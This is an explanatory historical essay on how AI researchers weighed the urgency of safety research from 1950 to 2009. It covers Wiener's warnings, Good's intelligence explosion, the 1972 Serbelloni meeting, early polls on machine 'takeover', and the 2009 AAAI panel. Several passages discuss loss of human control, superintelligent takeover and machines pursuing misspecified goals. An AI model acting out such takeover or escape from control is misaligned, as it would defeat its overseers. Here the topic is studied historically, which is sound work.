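# How researchers have judged the urgency of AI safety research, 1950 to 2026

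## What it means to call AI safety research urgent

AI safety research is work meant to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Since 1950, people who build or study AI have disagreed about when that work should start. Some have argued that it must begin long before dangerous systems exist, and others that most early work would be wasted because nobody could yet know what such systems would look like.

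AI safety research is a broad field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, described it to respondents as AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than at making systems more capable. The survey's examples included policy research and work on making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret.

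### The main terms

Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its makers or users intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it similarly and adds that current work tends to focus on how systems behave. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several uses of the word, including one in which a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users set. Anyone who uses the word that way can fairly say that AI companies already work on alignment every day, since customers want products that follow instructions. People worried about future systems escaping human control mean something else by alignment.

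Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines it similarly but notes that the term has no precise, universal definition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) takes AGI to mean systems better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by people, takes it to mean systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. A forecaster could date these two events ten years apart without contradiction, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends heavily on the definition used.

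Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, a definition *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It might arise through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki-style chronology, credits this idea to I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1965. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much AI safety research concerns far less severe risks.

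### Four questions in one judgement

To call research urgent is to say that delay would cost something. That is a different claim from saying that the research matters, and it rests on four judgements that people can make separately:

1. How bad would the harm be, and how likely is it?
2. When will the dangerous systems arrive?
3. How long must the safety work run before anyone can use its results? (This is its lead time.)
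4. Will work done now still be useful when those systems exist?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that the right time to worry about a risk depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the risk will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. The argument about lead time is hard to fault. But the asteroid's arrival date and nature are known, while both are in dispute for AI, so a sceptic could still question the analogy.

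A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. For years, arguments about urgency depended mostly on timelines. In *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away and that preparing for it could take decades, so they wanted to start immediately. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years and preferred to work on problems with existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks both positions made sense given their premises.

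A single year is a poor way to state a timeline, because most people's uncertainty is enormous. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, gives even odds of transformative AI by 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. By "transformative" Ord means, roughly, powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and fast enough at research to double the rate of scientific progress. Someone who hears only "2038" would plan badly for most of the 80% range.

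The judgement people most often leave unstated is whether today's work will keep its value. Ord calls one side of this problem nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a risk is, the harder it is to see what work will help with it. In the Forethought essay he notes that there had been no large language models nine years earlier, and that the core technology might change as much again by 2035. Research tied to the details of one generation of systems could then stop being useful. Training students or founding a research field keeps its value longer, and it also takes years to produce results.

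Two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about urgency, and surveys have found this among researchers. Grace and colleagues gave respondents Russell's argument that advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. A majority, 54%, called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on *today* than other problems in AI. Field, with a much smaller sample, found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures add up to 119%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a researcher may think a catastrophe is possible in principle and a proper concern of the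 profession, and still expect decades of notice.

People can also disagree about urgency even when they share a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same dates may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation quite differently.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a piece of safety work takes 15 years and that there is a 20% chance the dangerous systems arrive within that time. A team that starts today has a 20% chance of being late, and waiting for a clear sign can only increase that chance.

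How much the risk of being late rises depends on how the chance of arrival is spread over the years. The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same each year, about 1.5%, if the systems have not already arrived. The chance that they arrive within *t* years is then 1 − 0.8^(*t*/15), which gives the assumed 20% at 15 years and 31% at 25 years. A team that waits ten years and then needs fifteen years to do the work therefore has a 31% chance of being late.

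Now vary both numbers. With a 50% chance of arrival within 15 years, 0.5 replaces 0.8 in the formula.

| Chance of arrival within 15 years | Lead time | Chance of being late, starting today | Chance of being late, starting in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 7% | 20% |
| 20% | 15 years | 20% | 31% |
| 20% | 30 years | 36% | 45% |
| 50% | 5 years | 21% | 50% |
| 50% | 15 years | 50% | 69% |
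| 50% | 30 years | 75% | 84% |

Earlier arrival and longer lead times both raise the chance of being late, but a longer lead time can reduce the effect of delay. If the chance of arrival within 15 years is 50%, waiting ten years adds 29 percentage points to the chance of being late when the work takes five years, and only 9 points when it takes thirty. On these assumptions, work that takes thirty years will probably be late even if it starts now, so the value of starting lies in whatever a half-finished result is worth. Delay also adds little risk if, as a sceptic might estimate, the chance of arrival within 15 years is only 2%. A team whose work takes five years could then wait a decade and still have only a 2% chance of being late.

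Waiting for a clear sign works only if the sign comes further ahead of the systems than the lead time. If a team needs fifteen years and the sign comes five years ahead, the team will be late whether the systems arrive in 2035 or 2095. With twenty years' warning, it could wait for the sign and still finish in time. Ord, in the Forethought essay, thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us. He has no measurement to support this judgement, but anyone who recommends waiting for a sign has to believe that the uncertainty will resolve early enough to act.

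Ord also makes this kind of estimate about his own work. He reckons a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he sees about a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI comes within that time. A new book would therefore keep about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it, which is an argument against giving up on slow projects.

### Evidence of what researchers think

Whether AI researchers at a given time thought safety work was urgent is a question of fact. The evidence comes from panels, open letters, budgets and surveys, and all of it is incomplete.

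A panel brings selected experts together to work on a common text. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Panels are decent evidence of what informed people are willing to be associated with as a group, but much weaker evidence of what each member thinks, and whoever picks the members shapes the result.

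Open letters at least commit the people who sign them. In May 2023 many of the best-known figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement, which Field quotes, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But a letter doesn't record who read it and declined to sign, so readers can't calculate from the number of signatures what share of the field agreed. The 2023 statement also gives no date or lead time, so a signature shows that the signer took the danger seriously, but not how soon he or she thought any particular research had to start.

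Spending money shows more commitment than signing, but for a long time a few donors supplied much of the money, so budgets could change even when researchers' opinions did not. *Timeline of AI safety* records that grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety. It attributes the rise mostly to an increase in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum combined with an earlier pledge. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed from a cryptocurrency exchange, began funding the field, then collapsed with the exchange in November.

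### How to read a survey

Surveys are the only one of these sources for which researchers know how many people they asked, and therefore what share replied. Grace and colleagues had 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Field wrote to 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about 10%, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from one fellowship programme.

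A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, which is difficult to check. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared the two groups for a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that had a 20% response rate. It found that respondents had somewhat less-cited publication records and more often worked in universities. It concluded that the bias did not look worrying, but comparing careers does not show what the people who never replied thought.

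A more extreme case shows how much survey results can depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. AI researchers had given 5% in answer to a very similar question in 2023. The surveys also differed a little in wording and date, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

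The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order, so half the respondents gave that number or less. It often differs greatly from the mean, the ordinary average. On that 2023 question the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers that raised the mean. A newspaper could correctly print either figure, but neither represents a consensus.

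Question framing, the wording or form of a question, also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked other respondents the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although the two events sound nearly identical. The form of the question mattered too. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a combined answer of 17 years, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed dates implied 34 years.

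Grace and colleagues take this to suggest that even the pooled answers are an unreliable guide to the future, and they add that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. The surveys are more reliable as evidence of opinion, especially where researchers put the same question to similar people more than once, as the AI Impacts group has done since 2016. In 2023, the form of the question that draws later dates gave 34 years, which was still shorter than the 37 years of the combined forecast in 2022, so researchers' expectations had moved earlier on either form of the question.

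## 1950 to 1976: early warnings and the view that it was too soon to act

The first poll to ask computer scientists about machines taking over seems to date from 1972. Evidence from the two decades before consists mainly of lectures and articles by a few famous people, which show what some of them feared but give little idea of how many colleagues agreed.

### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, gave the talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He mainly defended the view that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains (Turing, 1951). *Mocking AI Panic*, a much later article on fears about AI, reports that he called the prospect of such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and expected them within the next millennium if they came at all. The article also quotes him as saying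 that, if they came, people should expect them to take control.

Turing made his forecast in passing, in a talk about something else. Its horizon of a thousand years gave people little reason to start work immediately, and he didn't propose any.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) began by disputing the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and that people must therefore always remain in charge.

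Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, then choose the legal move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the games it won, and continues with those weights. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours, such programs could play markedly better than the people who had programmed them. The programmers could no longer foresee the program's moves, even though they had written its rules for learning.

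Wiener's next argument was about speed, and it applies even to machines no cleverer than people. He granted that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does. But he argued that this could take far longer than the machine takes to act, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles work but send back no information about their position. In Wiener's commercial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and a huge stock of unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

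Wiener argued that if nobody can step in once a machine has started, its purpose has to be right at the outset. He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He worried most about nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. Stuart Russell was still making much the same argument about badly specified purposes nearly sixty years later.

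Wiener came closest to asking for research when he remarked that, to ward off disaster, human understanding of machines should develop *pari passu*, or in step, with their performance. Meeting that standard would require starting safety work at once and continuing it for as long as machines improve, whatever the timeline, but Wiener gave no programme for doing so. He closed by asking scientists to use their imagination to examine where their new powers might lead, and to stop assuming that faster is always better.

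Wiener thought the dangers of computers were urgent even though he did not expect superhuman machines soon. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he was asked whether machines might learn more than people, and he answered "certainly not for a long time, if ever". He called the idea of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". He was worried about intellectual laziness, which he already saw in how people used computers. He reckoned that they used them intelligently in 10 per cent of cases.

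Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, took a more relaxed view in the same magazine feature. He said people could no more stop computer technology than stop a river, but they could build dams and waterworks to control the flow. He added that the computer itself was no more at fault than a knife.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the best-known checkers program, so Wiener was using something very like Samuel's own achievement as evidence of danger. Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In its best-known passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary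 ones that follow from them by rules the programmer has laid down.

Samuel's reply was reasonable as an answer to the fear that computers will acquire a will of their own and turn on their makers, at least for the machines of 1960. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Samuel's claim that machines only carry out instructions and their consequences is close to a premise of Wiener's argument about purpose. It also doesn't refute Wiener's argument about speed, since a machine without a will can still act faster than anybody can follow.

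The two men's disagreement about originality was partly about the meaning of "put in". It can mean that the programmer wrote the rules from which every move follows, and in that sense Samuel was right. It can also mean that the programmer could have found the moves himself, and Samuel's own program was evidence against that. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, pointed out in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that the program had learned to play as well as a good county player, far better than Samuel did. He thought this had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

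Press reports presented the exchange as a contest between an alarmist and an industry. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes coverage that cast Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines ruling people, and Arthur Samuel as the IBM expert who replied. The fear also had a popular audience outside this dispute. *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* feature (Burck, 1964), traced it through the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein to the androids of science-fiction magazines.

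Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He had not changed his mind nearly two decades later. Commenting on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought that time had shown the fears to be largely unjustified.

Samuel noted that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain, and he admitted that new chips had greatly narrowed the gap. This weakened the reason for calm, but Samuel kept the same conclusion. Wiener had given no date for a disaster, so the years without one since 1960 neither refuted nor supported him.

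### Good's case for building the machine early

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Michie on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, had a much shorter timeline than Wiener. In a passage quoted in the later essay *Technological Singularity*, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine, now called a superintelligence, within the twentieth century. Good (1966) expected such a machine to start an intelligence explosion and to be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

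Irving John Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within about 35 years, thought it would change everything, and knew it would be useful only if people could control it. Yet he wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of the machine (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). His paper suggests plenty of new research, but mostly on how to build the machine rather than how to control it.

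His condition also has a hidden difficulty. A machine that will truthfully tell people how to control it is already under a good deal of control. People would have to solve that part of the control problem before the machine could help with the rest.

### The Serbelloni meeting

Michie put his friend's paper on the reading list for a meeting about the social effects of machine intelligence, held at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972. This was some 37 years before the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened its own panel on the long-term future of AI. The most detailed account of the meeting is *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023), by Rosamund Powell of the Alan Turing Institute. It draws on the papers of the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted the meeting, and those of Michie, who had spent almost two years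 arranging it.

The ten participants were Michie, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, John McCarthy, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh. McCarthy had organised the 1956 workshop at which artificial intelligence got its name. Balfour, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came as a "lay assessor".

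McCarthy attended the meeting, contrary to Margaret Boden's account. Boden, the only historian Powell found who had mentioned the meeting, wrote that he refused to join because it was too soon to speculate. The foundation's papers list him as an expert speaker, and his own papers for the event include a planned speech.

Nine of the ten worked in computing. William Olson, who ran the villa, said the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers as well as "computerologists". The reading was also narrow. Michie included an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computing professor and critic of the field, but not Wiener's article in *Science*.

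He relied heavily on a 1971 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, a former Edinburgh colleague who did not attend. Gregory argued that large effects often have origins nobody notices at the time. For example, horse-drawn buses had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people fell ill. He also thought that the most important questions about intelligent machines were moral ones, which nobody could settle by adding up outcomes.

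The participants nevertheless spent much of their time on forecasts. Michie gave them a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, with questions about when human-level machines would arrive and whether the risk of a "take-over" was significant. Green's unpublished outline of the discussion lists these dangers:

- people losing freedom as they hand decisions to machines
- people losing control of systems too complex to understand
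- automatic networks that run cities and disregard human values
- tools that help political megalomaniacs
- "democratic tyranny" through better ways of detecting, persuading and coercing people
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

They also had some remedies in mind. In *Nature* the following February, Michie explained the worry about cities: telephones, traffic, police and banking might all come to run on linked systems that inhabitants depended on but could no longer understand or control. Possible countermeasures included audits of computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and software to teach people how to use intelligent systems. Green's outline added state monitoring and control of access to large databases. Much of this would count as AI safety research today, so the group had at least a rough idea of what researchers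 could work on.

The outline also listed many benefits, from computer aids for artists to an "overwhelming" contribution to science. It classed the possibility of people merging with intelligent systems to form "mixed societies" as controversial rather than as a danger.

At the end, the group signed a joint conclusion. In it, they acknowledged that "increasingly important social consequences" were following from computing and automation, but they did not call for action or commit to further work. They wrote that more time would have to pass before machine intelligence was "developed to any significant degree".

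### Why the group waited

The phrase most often attached to this attitude is "too early to speculate", attributed to McCarthy. Powell's only source for it is a page of Boden's that Powell herself corrects about McCarthy's absence, so the words come second-hand from an account that got a closely related fact wrong. The evidence that others had such doubts is better. Balfour wrote to Michie that he was unsure "the time is yet right to embark on any such exercise", and Olson described similar concerns in the group. In his planned speech, McCarthy also gave a reason for patience. Like Good, he was counting on AI to help with the problems it raised, and he wrote that with it people would understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did then.

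Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous". She attributes it to threats to funding and to the researchers' own politically coloured hopes for the future. Michie's funding was under threat. The mathematician James Lighthill had just reviewed British AI research for the government, and his report, submitted in 1972, recommended moving money away from work like Michie's on robots. Michie knew this was coming before he settled the meeting's agenda. In April 1971 he had planned a meeting entirely about threats from AI, with a title that referred to researchers' social responsibility. By the time the meeting took place, the title referred to social implications instead, and the participants discussed good applications as well as bad ones.

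She is surely right that the group did not think it was too early to speculate, since they had just spent five days speculating. The funding motive is harder to establish. It fits the change of agenda quite well but the refusal to continue much less well, because Michie, whose funding Lighthill threatened most directly, tried harder than any other participant to continue.

After the meeting he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, though Balfour had told him that the others showed "rather little support". He tried to hold another conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money and participants. By then he was looking for help outside the field, from an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. Six of the other nine men at Serbelloni worked for American universities or companies, over which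 Lighthill had no say. Powell notes that governments in both countries were cutting money for basic research, but she does not show that this decided any participant's view, and she leaves individual motives to further research.

A simpler explanation is that researchers knew too little to do anything useful. The state of the art in 1972 makes this plausible. Michie's survey describes a Stanford robot that could assemble a water pump by touch from two pieces, a gasket and six screws. Programs at Edinburgh could pack simple objects and stack rings on pegs. Michie considered the ability to form general rules from particular cases central to intelligence, but it was also the ability researchers understood least.

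Later events support this explanation. Researchers largely abandoned the symbolic approach, in which programs follow explicit rules and logic, in favour of neural networks, which learn from data. Powell herself observes that the harms on the group's list came from methods its members had not considered. The half-century gap illustrates what Toby Ord calls nearsightedness, since a safety technique designed around the logic programs of 1972 would probably have been obsolete long before anyone needed it.

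But ignorance excuses only part of the delay. Michie wrote that the backbone of the city networks would develop anyway, out of ordinary computing. People could have drafted rules for access to large databases, or worked out how to audit a program, without knowing how to build a human-level machine. "Too early" was a poor reason to put off work on these dangers, and the motives Powell proposes, or lack of interest, look more likely. "Disingenuous" still seems too strong, because someone can sincerely believe both that AI will soon improve policy-making and that policy about AI should wait for it.

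Powell also does not report that anyone estimated how long the countermeasures would take to develop, so the participants could not have known whether they had time to wait.

### Michie's poll

Michie's article in *Nature* also reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they were roughly divided between those who expected computers with adult human intelligence in 20 years (about 1992), in 50 years (about 2022), and in more than 50 years. Hardly anyone expected them in less than 20 years.

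About half of those who replied rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines as "negligible". Most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so some of those who saw a substantial or overwhelming risk probably expected this benefit too.

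These answers are striking for 1972, particularly given the lack of support for Michie's proposed study, but they don't show that half the field was alarmed. Michie does not explain how he chose the 67, how many others declined to take part, or how many skipped the takeover question. AI Impacts could not tell whether he ran the poll, although Powell identifies it as the same questionnaire he had used at Serbelloni.

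The wording is also a problem. "Substantial" might mean a 5% chance to one person and 40% to another, and the question gave no date by which the takeover would have to happen. The poll also had no question about whether anyone should be working on the risk in 1972.

Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how machine intelligence would develop or affect society, and that for the time being one could only collect samples of subjective opinion.

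### Weizenbaum's attack on his colleagues

Four years after Serbelloni, Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He condemned machine intelligence researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to question what their work was doing to humanity. His 1972 article, which was on Michie's reading list, had already complained that the typical essay about computers ended by trusting the computer scientist to protect everybody else, and had argued that human questions needed "human answers".

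Colleagues, including McCarthy and Michie, took Weizenbaum's book as an attack and defended their discipline in reviews. Although Michie had tried to get the social effects of AI discussed, he accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy". He wrote that a committed scientist who believed, as he did, that reason and technology were on balance forces for good would react against the book. Historians have often portrayed Weizenbaum as a lone heretic facing a field that refused to think about consequences.

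Powell thinks this contrast is too neat, and the documents from Serbelloni support her view. Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group both worried about programs that nobody could understand, harmful side effects, and how intelligent machines would change people's image of themselves. The group wanted more research in response, including work on systems that could understand other systems. Weizenbaum, the fiercest critic within the field, distrusted technical solutions to what he saw as human problems and was not asking for technical safety research to start early.

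## 1980 to 2009: alarm from outside the field and the AAAI panel's reply

Many early forecasts predicted human-level AI between the 1970s and the 1990s, but it was not developed in that period. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said in the late 1950s that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (quoted in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of old forecasts). A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In the 1972 poll that Michie published, roughly a third of the computer scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence by about 1992.

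Researchers could hardly test a method for controlling an intelligent machine when they did not know how to build one. The evidence is thin, but most seem to have decided that the question of control was not worth pursuing. The people who raised it again mostly worked outside AI research.

### Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1993 essay and popularised the name "singularity" for the upheaval that would follow. He warned that the singularity might bring the "physical extinction of the human race" if people could neither prevent nor confine it (quoted in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on extreme risks from AI by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023).

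Bill Joy reached a much larger audience in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired* magazine. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might leave humanity with no future. His credentials made him hard to dismiss. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, pointed out in a reply that Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology. Joy repeated his worries on CNN and at meetings of the Aspen Institute. But he mainly wanted people to give up dangerous lines of research, so an AI researcher who agreed with him would have learned very little about what safety work to start.

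The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the most confident about dates. In books such as *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity in 2045 and expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress. He expected the singularity to go well, on the whole. His example shows that someone can predict a definite date without thinking safety research is urgent.

The astronomer Martin Rees, who worried a good deal about other catastrophes, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". He compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry the faithful up to heaven. Burden and colleagues call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the claims so far had neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. (Rees co-edited the book in which their chapter appears, but the description is fair.)

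### The Singularity Institute's case for starting early

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the group that eventually argued most directly for early safety research. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its official mission until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant roughly benevolent towards humanity. The institute later turned from building advanced AI to the safety problems such AI would pose, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when.

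Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft chapter on AI risk by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He later addressed an objection much like the Serbelloni group's in 1972. It held that Friendly AI may be important, but researchers know too little to tackle it and will fail or produce "anti-science" if they try now. Yudkowsky thought this was worth worrying about and gave several answers.

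He asked how long the objector had studied the matter before deciding that nobody could make progress. He thought the relevant knowledge already existed but was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other subjects, and no curriculum brought them together. He also argued that being unprepared for a problem does not remove the need to solve it. If researchers could not make progress, he wrote, they should find out how to become able to, and do so quickly.

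His most practical argument was that researchers would take years to train. Studies of outstanding performers, from composers to tennis players, suggested that nobody reaches the top of a field without at least ten years of effort. People who could make progress on Friendly AI would therefore have to start training full-time years before anyone urgently needed them. Since most of the research would come after those ten years, anyone starting from nothing would need a lead time of well over a decade.

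The argument works only if people can tell which subjects to study. Someone who spent those ten years on the wrong ones would have to start again. Yudkowsky's list leaned heavily on theories of ideal reasoning, but AI went on to advance mainly through neural networks. For a related reason, he was wary of large sums of money. He predicted that if a large foundation suddenly offered $100 million, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the result would be mostly noise. He wanted multi-year grants for young scientists who were already interested. He was asking for preparatory work, which means training people, raising funds or choosing priorities so that others can solve the problem later.

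In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) set out a fuller plan for the institute. They rejected Joy's remedy, partly because safe AI could bring enormous benefits and partly because competition would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. Under the heading "Is Concern Premature?" they admitted that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so nobody could be confident it would arrive in the next few decades. But nobody could rule out unforeseen advances either, and with so much at stake they thought it best to plan for the possibility.

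They also feared that waiting for human-level AI would leave too little time, because an AI that could do AI research as well as people might become superintelligent faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures.

Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that reducing the risks would get easier as advanced AI came closer. They therefore recommended work whose benefits would compound over time:

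- theory about systems that rewrite themselves while keeping stable goals
- research on emulating the brains of people with known motives
- models of how AI and its risks might grow
- better forecasting, and better ways for countries to cooperate and avoid an arms race.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the AI researchers' association AAAI, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. He explained in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he felt the association would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He too brought up the Rapture, and said technologists were "replacing religion".

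AAAI lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Margaret Boden, the historian who had written about the Serbelloni meeting. Vinge, Joy, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were not on the list. The members talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

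Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report published that August, described the work of three subgroups.

| Subgroup | Chair | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control | David McAllester | Intelligence explosion, the singularity, loss of control |
| Shorter-term challenges | Milind Tambe | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, criminal and hostile uses |
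| Ethical and legal issues | David Waltz | Liability, high-stakes decisions, machines that simulate feelings |

McAllester's subgroup reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for autonomous systems. It complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the many opportunities and problems of ordinary applications. The panel as a whole was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

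The panel therefore suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to educate the public about AI's promise and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, believed in something very like the intelligence explosion that the panel overall doubted. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports a conversation with him on the subject. He would not commit to a date for the singularity, but he thought it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected computers that people could easily converse with, and then a "chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improved itself. Horvitz and Selman reported only the panel's overall view and did not say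 how many members dissented.

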